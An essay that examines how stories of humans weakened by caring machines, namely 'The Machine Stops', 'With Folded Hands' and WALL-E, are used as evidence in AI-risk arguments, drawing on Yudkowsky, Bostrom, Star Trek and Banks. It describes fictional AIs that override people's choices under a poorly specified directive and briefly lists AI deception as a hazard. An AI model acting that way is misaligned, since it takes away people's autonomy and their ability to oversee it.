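# Generalizing from fictional evidence about benevolent AI futures

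## Stories of people weakened by kind machines, and their use in argument

Fictional evidence is an event in a story that someone treats as a real example of what happens in the world. It often appears in discussions of artificial intelligence because nobody has experienced the future being discussed, but many people have seen films about it. The killer robot is the familiar example. Other stories depict benevolent AI futures, in which very capable, well-meaning AI systems look after people. In these stories, the machines keep everyone fed, safe and entertained, and the people grow weak. A common reply to hopeful accounts of advanced AI is that they sound like *WALL-E*, the 2008 Pixar film about a spaceship whose passengers have grown too fat and idle to look after themselves.

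The claim that a caring AI would turn humanity into those passengers is easy to understand, but it mixes predictions about what people will do with a judgement about how they ought to live, without any indication of what would support either. The stories behind it also differ from each other more than their reputation suggests, so their plots are described here in some detail.

### Three plots

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), nearly all of humanity lives underground, each person alone in a six-sided room where buttons bring food, music, clothes and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, has no teeth or hair and is horrified when sunlight almost touches her. Her son Kuno builds up his muscles by pacing the railway platforms, then climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface, where he can barely breathe. The Machine's repair apparatus, a mass of long white worms,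 drags him back. His escape changes nobody's mind. The authorities abolish the respirators that people need outdoors, and the population begins to worship the Machine. Years later, it begins to fail. The bath water stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy, but people complain for a while and then get used to it, since no one alive understands the whole system. When the Machine stops, the city collapses and Vashti and Kuno die with the rest, Kuno still believing that a few people who live on the surface will carry on.

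Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the American magazine Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One day he finds a new shop full of humanoids, which are small, graceful black robots controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every household a free trial and take over local businesses. Underhill's bank cuts off his credit, and a humanoid politely tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings. According to Schlock Value's blog review, *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), the humanoids go on to forbid people to shave themselves or open their own doors, and they treat the resulting misery with brain surgery. Sledge, the scientist who created the humanoids and has been fleeing them ever since, tries to destroy the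 central brain, but they have known about his plan all along. They remove the relevant knowledge from his head, and Underhill decides that his best chance is to pretend to be happy.

*WALL-E* takes place in 2805, seven centuries after a corporation called Buy n Large evacuated humanity from an Earth covered in rubbish. On the starliner Axiom, people ride in hovering chairs while robots bring them whatever they want. WALL-E, a rubbish-compacting robot still at work on Earth, finds a living seedling. The seedling reaches the ship's captain, McCrea, who watches recordings of Earth and decides that the passengers must go home. The autopilot, AUTO, has a secret order never to return, and it mutinies. McCrea stands up from his chair and switches it off. The ship returns to Earth, where humans and robots begin repairing the planet together.

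All three stories have what can be called a decline-and-rebellion plot. People in the care of machines have decayed, and one character sees this and resists the carer, successfully or not. The worms carry Kuno home, and the humanoids erase Sledge's knowledge. Only McCrea wins, and he has robots on his side.

The carer also differs from story to story. Forster's Machine is hardly kind. Its ruling committee punishes offenders by putting them out to die in the open air, and the bones of people expelled after an earlier "Great Rebellion" still lie around the exits. It is unclear whether the Machine has a mind. AUTO causes trouble because nobody has updated the instruction it follows, which the head of Buy n Large recorded in 2110, when Earth was too toxic to live on. Only Williamson wrote about machines that mean well, work perfectly and do terrible harm *because* of their purpose, so his is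 the only one of the three stories that is squarely about a benevolent AI future. Even his premise allows different endings. He later wrote a novel about the same robots, which Kirkus Reviews (1995) found more hopeful than the story.

### How the stories enter serious discussion

Stories of people weakened by kind machines also appear in arguments about AI risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists eight "speculative hazards" through which advanced AI might permanently curtail humanity's potential, including weaponization, deception by AI systems, and what AI risk researchers call enfeeblement. The paper describes enfeeblement as the erosion of know-how as people delegate a growing number of important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself and depends on them completely, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E".

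A reader could strike the film from that sentence and lose no step of the reasoning, and Hendrycks and Mazeika leave *WALL-E* out when they return to enfeeblement in an appendix. The process they describe there also differs from the one in the film. In the appendix, organisations cede control to AI because they have to keep up with faster rivals, and people who no longer matter economically have little reason to learn anything. The film's passengers have no rivals to keep up with, and they decline because everything is done for them. The illustration is otherwise harmless, but a reader who remembers the film may come away with a vivid idea of the wrong mechanism.

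Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI, has used Forster in much the same way. He begins his discussion of enfeeblement with children who grow up in the wild. They may learn to survive, but they do not speak, write poetry or wonder about physics. Russell concludes that scientific curiosity comes from thousands of years of culture and does not arise by nature. A society with very capable machines would therefore have to work out what kind of culture still produces curious and independent adults, and at that point he recommends "The Machine Stops". His argument, too, does not depend on the story. Someone could dispute it by asking how much an abandoned infant with no upbringing can reveal about a well-schooled adult with a robot servant, and Forster's plot would not help settle that question.

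Other writers give the fiction more weight. A post on the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy quotes an article by Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which argues that AI systems take over moral choices that humans should make and isolate people from one another. The post then says that society is well on its way to the dystopia of "The Machine Stops". The isolation resembles Forster's, but Hartzog and Silbey's argument in that passage is about institutions, which they say lose the solidarity and room for honest debate they need to adapt. Forster's dystopia also includes a religion of the Machine and a population that dies when the air gives out. The passage supports, at most, the claim that society is moving toward such a dystopia, not that it will end up there.

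There is also the opposite complaint, that films make people too calm about AI. A piece on Russell in the magazine Air Mail notes that hardly anyone listened when he began describing AI as both an opportunity and a threat in the 1990s, and raises the possibility that Hollywood had lulled the public. If films can make people either too calm or too frightened, the feeling a film leaves is a poor guide to which error its viewer is making.

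### Four claims in one picture

"We would end up like the people in *WALL-E*" sounds like one statement. It contains at least four:

1. People will become dependent on the machines.
2. Dependence will destroy their abilities.
3. Such a life is a bad one.
4. People will revolt against it.

A story about people weakened by kind machines combines three predictions, that people will become dependent, lose their abilities and eventually revolt, with a value judgement that their life is bad. Each of these claims needs its own support, but the story presents them all through the same characters, so an audience that accepts the characters has accepted every claim. Outside the story, the claims can be assessed separately. Suppose a person thinks that dependence is 70% likely, that lost abilities are 70% likely if dependence comes, and that revolt is 70% likely if both do. That person should give the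 whole sequence about a 34% chance, and still has to judge whether the life in question would be bad.

Dependency here means that people rely on machines for things they can no longer do or decide for themselves. It is the easiest of the four to believe in, partly because so much of it exists already. Most city dwellers could not supply their own clean water if the taps ran dry, and few of them think of this as decay. Anyone forecasting dependence on AI has to establish which tasks people would hand over and whether they would keep any means of taking them back. Dependency begins differently in each of the three stories. In Forster, a general desire for comfort goes too far. In Williamson, it starts with a free trial that soon stops being optional. In *WALL-E*, it starts with an emergency evacuation that was supposed to last five years. Each route would call for a different precaution, and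 a speaker who simply says "WALL-E" has not specified which route they have in mind.

Predicting lost abilities goes further than predicting dependence. People can depend on machines for water and remain competent at everything else, so anyone who forecasts enfeeblement has to explain why the loss would spread from the tasks people hand over to their skills and judgement in general. The stories illustrate this poorly. In Forster's world the authorities examine every infant at birth and destroy the ones who promise to be strong, and they refuse Kuno permission to become a father because he is the wrong type. His contemporaries are feeble at least partly because of this selective breeding. Williamson's people do not lose their skills through disuse. Underhill enjoys working with his hands and mends a screen door on the evening after he first meets the humanoids, who later prohibit such work.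 The film is the only one of the three in which comfort alone does the damage, and the damage is mild enough that a man whose people have lived in chairs for centuries can stand up when he needs to. Kuno, too, recovers a good deal of strength by exercising in his room. Someone worried about enfeeblement would want to know whether people could regain real skills so easily after generations without practice.

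Facts about robots or muscles can't settle whether such a life is bad without some view of what makes a life go well, and the stories suggest several different views. Vashti, in Forster's "The Machine Stops", is mostly content. She has thousands of acquaintances, a steady supply of what she calls ideas, and no wish to be anywhere else, although she sometimes applies for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly. Forster rejects her world for two reasons. Life there is thin and bodiless even while everything works, and one day everything will stop working. A sufficiently reliable machine, or a population that kept a few good mechanics, would meet the second objection but not the first. Anyone who cites the story against AI ought to say which objection they mean.

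Williamson's humanoids never break down, so the objection to them has to be about freedom or about having something worthwhile to do. Even readers of the story disagree over where the harm begins. The reviewer at Schlock Value is happy for the robots to take all the jobs, arguing that people explore and learn better when they don't have to worry about basic needs, and objects only when the humanoids start to forbid hobbies. The same reviewer says the story's main plot hole is that such intelligent and benevolent machines fail to notice that boredom and confinement are bad for people. This is a fair objection to using the story as a forecast, but it assumes that the machines' builder gave them a full understanding of human welfare. Sledge instead gave them one short directive. On this reading, "With Folded Hands" is about a badly specified goal, and it is a stronger argument against careless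 instructions than against machines that look after people.

The stories give little support to the idea that people would revolt. Nearly everyone in Forster's city puts up with each new defect, and when the beds fail to appear, people first suspect a saboteur and call for his punishment. Their ancestors' Great Rebellion had already failed. Underhill ends up pretending to be content. Only the film supports the belief that people would rise up and win. That belief is also hard to reconcile with the prediction of lost abilities, because the more thoroughly a population has forgotten how to decide and act for itself, the less likely it is to organise a rebellion, let alone run a planet afterwards. Someone who expects both has to explain where the capable rebels would come from. The two expectations also call for different responses. If people could be relied on to throw off a smothering machine,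 enfeeblement would correct itself. Otherwise, the only safe time to prevent it would be before it began.

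## The rationalist critique of fictional evidence

The best-known objection to arguing from stories comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. He helped found the rationalist community, a loose movement centred on the website LessWrong whose members try to understand and avoid common errors of reasoning. According to LessWrong's entry *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. He made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody who mentioned these stories thought they were true, but Yudkowsky believed they did damage anyway, in several ways. He was mostly thinking of hostile machines, so it isn't obvious which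 of his arguments also count against the claim that people decay when machines look after them.

### What makes a good story

Yudkowsky builds on a point by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveys the ways in which humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Bostrom argued that if television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating the probability of futures that make good stories, because those will feel more familiar. He called this good-story bias. His example was the sudden extinction of humanity, with no warning and no successor. This may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch, so few people make films about it and audiences may come to find it far-fetched. To correct for the bias,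 Bostrom suggests giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

Bostrom asked readers to suppose that films shape intuitions about the future. He did not show that they do, and he went on to say that the data on how people misjudge risks are ambiguous.

If the bias is real, Bostrom's correction should shift probability from dramatic futures to dull ones. The rebellion is the most obviously dramatic part of the decline-and-rebellion plot, so a future like the one in *WALL-E*, with McCrea's fight against the autopilot, should look less likely compared with two duller ones. In one, a population loses its skills over two centuries without ever noticing. In the other, people hand over most of their work, forget some skills, keep others and are fairly content. The correction therefore doesn't simply make human decay less likely, and it gives no guide to how much probability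 each of the duller futures should get.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, and that storytelling has different requirements from forecasting. His later essay "Serious Stories" discusses why stories need trouble. In the comments under the earlier essay, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg added that people overrate science fiction because they remember the hits. They remember that Arthur C. Clarke thought of geostationary satellites and John Brunner of computer worms, but rarely think of the space pirates who navigated by slide rule while their robots served rum. Sandberg had also collected stories about enhanced human intelligence, and was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained about its effects. Forster may owe some of his reputation as a prophet to the same selective memory. Modern readers recognise his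 people who talk to each other only through machines, but tend to overlook the worship of the Machine and the long white worms.

### One line through many futures

Yudkowsky thinks that even a story by a writer with no taste for drama would be a poor forecast, because a story cannot assign a probability to each possible outcome. He illustrates this with a parody in which Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters. The weapon is a titanium Space Sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%, and the remaining 5% covers outcomes too minor to list. There is also a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead of him. A whole novel written this way would be unreadable. Yudkowsky writes that an author has to decide what happens, even if the characters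 don't know.

One commenter replied that chance would not make a story realistic. The commenter had once tried writing fiction with the rules of a role-playing game to make the plot more surprising. Yudkowsky answered that how the plot was chosen was irrelevant. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die and then announces that the stock market will fall has not analysed the stock market. An analyst has to be able to give a 60% chance that the market rises and a 40% chance that it falls, whereas a fiction writer has to pick one outcome.

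This argument applies strongly to stories about human decay, because real enfeeblement would probably affect some people more than others. A forecaster could suggest that a quarter of the population would stop learning anything difficult, half would carry on much as before, and the rest would study harder because they finally had the time. In *WALL-E*, nearly every passenger on the Axiom has the same habits. Forster made Kuno an exception, but he needed one for the plot.

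Many stories may be no better as evidence than one. Invented events are an unrepresentative data set, according to a summary of Yudkowsky's essay that LessWrong reposted in 2011 as *Seq Rerun The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing*. If people decay in nine out of ten stories about kind machines, that shows how often writers choose decay. The writers also read each other's work. Another commenter on the essay observed that authors who write about the past or present can draw on real examples, while science fiction draws largely on other science fiction.

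### Finding one possibility among very many

Yudkowsky's most technical argument is that someone has to pick a scenario out of all the possible ones before anyone can evaluate it, and that picking the right one takes evidence.

He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds on a hypothesis. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* explains the idea with a lottery in which players match six numbers out of seventy, giving 131,115,985 possible combinations. A box always beeps for the winning combination but also beeps for one losing combination in four. A beep is four times as likely for the winner as for a loser, so it multiplies the odds by four and is worth two bits. If fourteen independent boxes all beep, they supply 28 bits and multiply the odds by about 268 million. A ticket that started at roughly 1 to 131 million is then about 2 to 1 in favour.

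In the essay on fiction, Yudkowsky calls it a 100-bit proposition that AIs will put people into capsules as in *The Matrix*. He complains that anyone who opens with it lacks the 98 bits needed to make it worth considering. A 100-bit proposition is one possibility among about 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones, or roughly a million million million million million. Doubling the odds once for each bit gives the following:

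| Evidence gathered | Odds on the scenario | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 2<sup>100</sup> | effectively zero |
| 98 bits | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 bits | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 107 bits | 128 to 1 | over 99% |

The first 98 bits of evidence only bring the scenario up to one chance in five, and nine more make it nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find the right possibility, and a person who begins with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. Yudkowsky makes the same point about real science in *Einstein's Arrogance*, arguing that if Einstein had enough evidence to single out the equations of general relativity, he probably had enough to be very confident in them.

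He later named this error in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. In its example, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with almost no clues. One detective suggests that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane, since he could have done it. So could anyone else in town, but once the detective names Snodgrass, the police will be discussing him.

Yudkowsky offers no method for counting the bits in a film, so the figure of 100 bits is not a measurement. One commenter complained that all the probabilities in the essay were made up. The same pattern would hold with a different figure, though. For a 50-bit scenario, the first 48 bits would again raise its probability to one in five.

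A better objection is that strong evidence can be easy to get. Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, points out that when he tells someone his name, the odds that he is called Mark Xu go from about one in a million to perhaps 20 to 1 in favour. That is around 24 bits of evidence from two words. Marcello Herreshoff replied, in a discussion of *Strong evidence is common*, that such huge ratios mostly occur when something first makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering. Yudkowsky says films fail at that stage. A film could provide evidence this strong if its plot depended on what the future will be like in the way that Xu's answer depends on his name. But Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to the thing one wants to know about, and no such link connects the year 2805 to a script written before 2008.

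How much this matters for human decay depends on the specific claim. The full plot of *WALL-E*, from the evacuation to the captain's victory over the autopilot, is very specific, and anyone who expects exactly that future makes the same mistake as the detective who singles out Snodgrass without evidence.

The bare claim is that people become much less able to look after themselves when machines look after them for a long time. It has few details, and according to *What can we learn from Bayes about reasoning?*, cutting burdensome details raises a hypothesis's prior probability. If there were eight equally likely answers to the question of what prolonged care does to human abilities, three bits of evidence would bring this one to about even odds. The everyday experience of forgetting a language one never speaks might supply some of that evidence. Nobody needs the film to find the hypothesis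 either, since Hendrycks and Mazeika reached enfeeblement by thinking about competition between organisations, and Russell by thinking about education.

The argument about locating a hypothesis therefore hardly applies to enfeeblement itself, but it still applies to people who stop after the first of the eight answers. The question "Would we end up like *WALL-E*?" covers only one possible outcome. Skills might instead survive as hobbies, a machine might insist that people practise, or the population might split between those who keep learning and those who don't.

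### What a remembered film does to a discussion

Yudkowsky also objects to how films set the terms of a debate. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies defeating humans after a long struggle, and asks who will win and who should. This makes it hard to ask how many different kinds of mind engineers could build, or how much the outcome depends on starting conditions. Journalists would ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes.

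This may be his most damaging argument against starting a discussion of AI with *WALL-E*. The film presents a choice between comfort and independence. People who accept that choice will argue about whether the passengers are happy, or whether they would ever leave their chairs. They are less likely to ask what sort of care an AI system should provide. It could teach people to do things rather than do everything for them, and it could leave the important decisions to them. Anyone with a hopeful account of AI also has to begin by explaining how it differs from life on the film's cruise ship.

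People can also recall a film as evidence without quite believing it. Viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story, so in some sense they didn't believe it. Yet when Yudkowsky said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. To him, they seemed to be treating the film as a historical case from another planet much like this one. He links this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an instance comes to mind. He also suggests that if a glimpse of a single word can shift people's estimates, a two-hour film must distort them far more. That last step is a guess, and he cites no experiment with films to support it.

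If he is right about the memory, the decay claim is especially vulnerable to his critique. No society has ever lived entirely in the care of machines, so people who try to think of one have no real case to recall and think of the Axiom instead.

Yudkowsky's argument about categories is less troublesome here. A person who sees three zebras forms a category and expects the next striped horse to be fast and good to eat. Viewers of *Star Trek* who see three Borg, a race of people merged with machines, do the same. When somebody later mentions connecting brains to computers, they expect cold people in black leather who walk with heavy steps. Yudkowsky calls this a stereotype based on "literally zero evidence". Vashti, Williamson's townspeople and the Axiom's passengers could easily form a similar category, the feeble wards of the machines. But everybody has met real people whom others look after,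 such as children, hospital patients and the idle rich. They vary enormously, so a reasoner can check the stereotype against them. The check is rough, because their carers are human and usually leave them plenty to do for themselves.

Yudkowsky worried most that other people's imagination replaces our own. He quotes a passage by Robert Pirsig about a student who could not write about the town of Bozeman. She was trying to repeat things she had heard, could remember nothing worth repeating, and didn't realise that she could look for herself. Similarly, someone with the Axiom in mind may never try to work out what an ordinary day with a very capable AI carer would be like, or what people would still quarrel about.

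However, one exchange in the comments shows that fiction can also prompt a real argument. Under the First Law in Asimov's robot stories, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. One reader of the stories reasoned that robots that took this literally would have to stop people from eating ice cream, climbing rocks and having babies, and would end up locking everyone in padded cells. Another commenter pointed out that this was the premise of Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which the reader had never read. The reader had reached the same plot by working out what the rule implies. This fits Wei Dai's later reply to Yudkowsky that fiction can supply a hypothesis without supplying evidence. But the argument applies only to machines that follow such a rule to the letter, and it does not support the idea that being looked after weakens people in general.

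### A fallacy, or just weak evidence?

Yudkowsky once caught himself generalizing from fictional evidence. In a discussion about AI, somebody remarked that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think that connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much. They cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

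Yudkowsky distinguishes between treating a fictional event as evidence and treating the author's choice to depict it as evidence. Nobody can argue from the fact that Tunç was crippled, because there is no such fact. But one may say that Vinge chose to depict him as crippled, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's best forecast. Yudkowsky writes that this would give the author's choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". Although his title contains the words "logical fallacy", he does not say that this weight is zero.

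A later commenter thought Yudkowsky had been too hard on himself. If the question was what Vinge believed, it did matter that Vinge had taken away most of the character's hardware, and Yudkowsky's indignant reply was a good one. This seems right. It also shows how a novel could be evidence about the world. The plot is a clue to what the author thinks, and the author's opinion is a clue to what will happen. Either inference can be weak. With Williamson even the first is uncertain, since he wrote about the same humanoids in a story and a novel, and Kirkus found the novel more hopeful.

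Work on other supposed fallacies supports treating this as a matter of degree. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), Hahn and Oaksford examined three textbook examples: the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope. They found that each has the same structure as widely accepted arguments, and concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content, not their form. "Nobody has found any side effects, so the drug is safe" is a poor argument if nobody has looked, but a good one after several large trials. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they developed this into a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content.

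Arguments from fiction can be sorted in the same way. "An engineer who designs care robots wrote a story in which the patients stop walking" deserves some attention, particularly if the engineer was trying to be realistic. "The passengers in *WALL-E* can barely walk" deserves very little, because the filmmakers had many reasons unrelated to forecasting for drawing them that way. Both arguments are fallacies under LessWrong's short definition, which covers any real-world conclusion drawn from statements invented for fiction. Yudkowsky's own position, judging by the Tunç passage, is less strict. The word "fallacy" fits people who treat the Axiom as something that happened, but it is too strong for people who treat Forster as a thoughtful man with an opinion, as long as they remember it was one man's opinion.

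### Films as shorthand

Many people mention a film without using it as evidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika infer nothing from *WALL-E*, so objecting that the film is invented, or that it shows only one future, does not answer them. Bostrom did the same thing in the paper that introduced good-story bias, where he describes a world government that permanently halts progress and calls Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* "a well-known scenario of this type". He also grants in a footnote that fiction can give people some imaginative acquaintance with disasters that nobody has lived through.

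The arguments about framing and borrowed imagination still apply to shorthand, because they concern its effect on the listener's thinking, whatever the speaker meant. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared film references to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. Saying "You saw *The Matrix*?" takes a second, while fully explaining what it is to live in a virtual world takes far longer. But the listener receives a noisy copy of the idea, and the commenter admitted to having underestimated the noise. *WALL-E* introduces this kind of noise when it brings the wrong mechanism to mind for readers of Hendrycks and Mazeika.

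Sandberg faced this problem when writing a paper about self-replicating machines that might roam the galaxy destroying civilisations, an idea familiar from Fred Saberhagen's "berserker" novels. He credited Saberhagen with the concept but didn't discuss the novels further, since they had little else to contribute. When he gave a talk on the subject, some of the audience stopped taking the question seriously, apparently because it now sounded like science fiction. Another commenter had asked about citing *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an AI whose moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer never considered. Sandberg thought the example would make the problem clearer, but that its vividness would also inflate people's estimates of the risk.

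His rule of thumb was to cite fiction only when it is directly relevant, there is a valid reason to credit it, and it won't make it too much harder for the reader to think about the argument. By that standard, a writer warning about careless instructions to a powerful machine has a much better reason to cite Williamson than Hendrycks and Mazeika had to cite *WALL-E*.

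## Why stories need trouble, and what that does to a good future

Bostrom's idea of good-story bias depends on some futures making better stories than others. A future in which things go well is at a disadvantage, because readers want something to go wrong. This demand for conflict is the first part of the narrative filter, the selection and reshaping of imagined futures to make a story work, whether or not the result is probable. It strongly affects benevolent AI futures, because a machine that looks after people well keeps solving the problems a plot needs.

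### Pain, disaster and volume

In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky recalls that as a child he couldn't write fiction because he made things go well for his characters, just as he wanted them to go well in real life. He had been setting up problems and resolving them, and he learned from two writers that he should have been making them worse. Orson Scott Card, a science fiction novelist, taught that stories are about people's pain. Jack Bickham taught that every scene must end in disaster, so the small steps of a plot have to go wrong too. If the heroine goes to ask for a key, for example, the owner should refuse or give her one that no longer fits the lock.

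He concludes that the criteria for the best story differ from those for the best life. Most people haven't been shot at by an assassin in a long time, and they don't feel their lives are emptier for it. The great stories he lists, from the *Iliad* to *The Godfather*, are tragedies that hardly anyone would choose to live through. Yet he finds stories without trouble almost unbearable. He complains that some successful novelists, late in their careers, write villains who give up and apologise before the final battle, and he compares reading this to hearing a fingernail scrape on a blackboard.

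Yudkowsky also mentions a rule that stories have to shout, because a reader's brain is so far from the page that events and feelings need about ten times their natural volume to have any effect. An audience would barely notice mild enfeeblement, such as people getting somewhat worse at arithmetic and at finding their way around. Pixar's passengers can hardly walk. The demand for conflict favours futures with trouble in them, and the need to shout then enlarges the trouble, so anyone correcting for both should adjust their estimate of how *bad* the decay would be as well as how likely it is.

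A writer who begins with machines that meet every need has only a few sources of trouble. The machines can break down, as in Forster, or their care can itself do the harm, as in Williamson. Either choice leads easily into the decline-and-rebellion plot. The writer can also keep the good society intact and bring in an enemy from outside, or let people keep quarrelling about things no machine can give them.

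### Orwell's toothache

George Orwell thought the difficulty went deeper than writers' habits. In a 1943 *Tribune* essay signed "John Freeman", he argued that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. He thought the Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat, and because Christmas comes only once a year. He could find no convincing picture of lasting happiness. H. G. Wells's utopias have no war, poverty or disease, he wrote, but hardly anyone wants to live in them. He found the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels* dreary, and noted that Christian writers who describe hell in minute detail say little about heaven beyond gold and hymns.

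Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. They try to make permanent something that was valuable because it was temporary. Overworked people in pre-industrial societies, for example, imagined heaven as endless rest. The spaceship Axiom in *WALL-E* fits this pattern almost exactly, since its five-year cruise lasted seven centuries.

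The comparison also applies to a lot of hopeful talk about AI. "Nobody will have to work" sounds wonderful to a tired person, but it leaves out what anyone will do on the thousandth morning. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world worth living in, Yudkowsky tells them to picture a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while, rather than the moment when that person first hears the good news.

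Orwell's evidence was his own reading, and it mostly shows that happiness is hard to *describe*. He still thought a better world was worth aiming at. Men were dying in the snow in Russia that Christmas, and he thought making such things impossible was a good objective even though nobody could describe a peaceful world in detail. He also treated the fear of comfort as a political force. He read *Brave New World* as an expression of that fear, and named the wish to escape a too comfortable world as one of the sources of fascism. People had this fear long before anyone expected computers to look after them.

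### A starship where nobody quarrels

Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, gave television writers an unusually strict version of this problem. He wanted no personal conflict among the crew of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987. Poverty and disease had disappeared in the show's future, so people had nothing petty left to fight about. Forgotten Trek's *Writing The Next Generation*, a history of the programme, quotes him defending the rule shortly before his death in 1991. He said people from this ideal world could hardly have "the same smallness people have today".

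The writers called his restrictions the Roddenberry Box. *Moore On Escaping 'The Box'* (T'Bonz, 2008) reports that Ronald D. Moore, who joined in the third season, said the writers railed against it every day. Moore thought the rule made no logical or dramatic sense, and pointed out that the original 1960s series had been full of jealousy and even racial prejudice.

The media scholars Roberta Pearson and Máire Messenger Davies, who interviewed the programme's makers, described two of the workarounds to Henry Jenkins in *Why Star Trek Still Matters*. Moore had written an episode called "The Bonding", about a boy whose mother dies. Roddenberry objected that nobody grieved in this advanced age. Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, accepted this and built the episode around the boy not crying, which he thought was the freakiest thing anyone had ever seen. The ship's counsellor then had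 to reach the feelings underneath. In "Family", Moore had Captain Picard physically fight his brother. Roddenberry wanted the fight cut, but Piller and the producer Rick Berman overruled him.

More often the writers found trouble outside the crew. Piller admitted to forcing a parasite, an asteroid or some dripping goo into stories about a character. By the sixth season they had dropped these routine second plots because, as the producer Jeri Taylor said, the ship was in jeopardy every week and it was getting stale. The spin-off *Deep Space Nine* made the outside trouble permanent. Its officers lived on a run-down alien space station among people who didn't much want them there. This let the officers still get on with each other, as Berman explained to the Los Angeles Times in 1993.

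Anyone who treated the episodes as a sample of life in Roddenberry's future would overestimate how often starships are nearly destroyed and learn little about the society the ships come from, which is the part Roddenberry cared about.

One first-season episode, "When the Bough Breaks", is about a seemingly perfect society whose people have forgotten how to control the computer that runs it. Forgotten Trek traces nearly every element of that plot to episodes from the 1960s. The writers could not show decay in their own good society, so they showed it on another planet, in a form similar to Forster's "The Machine Stops".

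The case doesn't prove that drama needs quarrels, though. *Piller 'Had a Great Decade' With 'Star Trek'* (Michelle, 2003) reports that Piller came to like the Box because it stopped his staff from reusing tired human stories and made them write more original ones. Moore once said that the conflict was still there, only at a lower volume. The programme was also the top-rated syndicated show on American television when *Deep Space Nine* began. Roddenberry's rule made good stories harder to write, but evidently not impossible, at least for writers who could bend it.

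### The Culture and its edges

The crew of the Enterprise use clever computers but run their own ship. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined something closer to a benevolent AI future. In his Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and the large artificial habitats. Banks explains in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) that nobody there has to work, manners take the place of laws, and people usually live for more than three centuries. Humans aboard the ships rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

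Banks openly said that he put little of this in the novels. He told io9, a science fiction website, that most of what the Culture does is "totally, boringly peaceful", and that he concentrated on the violent parts because they made the most vivid stories. He often told those stories through people who distrusted or opposed the Culture, since a book that only praised it would bore readers. In *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011) he said that trillions of people having a brilliant time would be boring to write and read about, so he wrote about the edges, where the Culture meddles in less advanced societies. He told Jude Roberts (2014), who interviewed him for a doctorate on the novels, that he had invented the Culture because he already had a ferociously capable mercenary for a hero and wanted him to work for the good side.

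Banks is unusually open about the narrative filter in his own work. Readers of the Culture novels meet mostly spies, wars and malcontents, and he says this is no guide to how his imaginary citizens live. The novels are therefore not evidence that a society run by kind machines would be violent.

But the citizens' contentment is no better as evidence, because Banks stipulated that too. He gave them improved genes and a lifelong education that regularly reminds them that their ease took work, so that the Culture would not slide into what he called terminal decadence. He also gave them glands that release drugs on command, and he had an ingenious argument for why this is safe. If most people chose to spend most of their time drugged, the society would know that something was badly wrong with its reality and would try to fix it. This is an interesting idea about how people in the care of machines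 might notice their own decline, but it is a hopeful one, because they would have to notice it while spending most of their time drugged.

Banks thought it was possible to write about peaceful life. He told io9 that he could imagine a sort of campus novel set in the Culture, full of anguished relationships, but that it would bore him and his existing readers. He told Roberts that campus novels, and "Hampstead" novels about comfortable Londoners, were relatively utopian fiction, because their characters needn't worry about keeping a roof over their heads. Much published fiction is like this, and love affairs and wounded pride give it enough conflict. Stories need some sort of difficulty, but the need for *disaster* comes partly from the adventure genre, to which most films about AI belong.

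### How lopsided the fiction is

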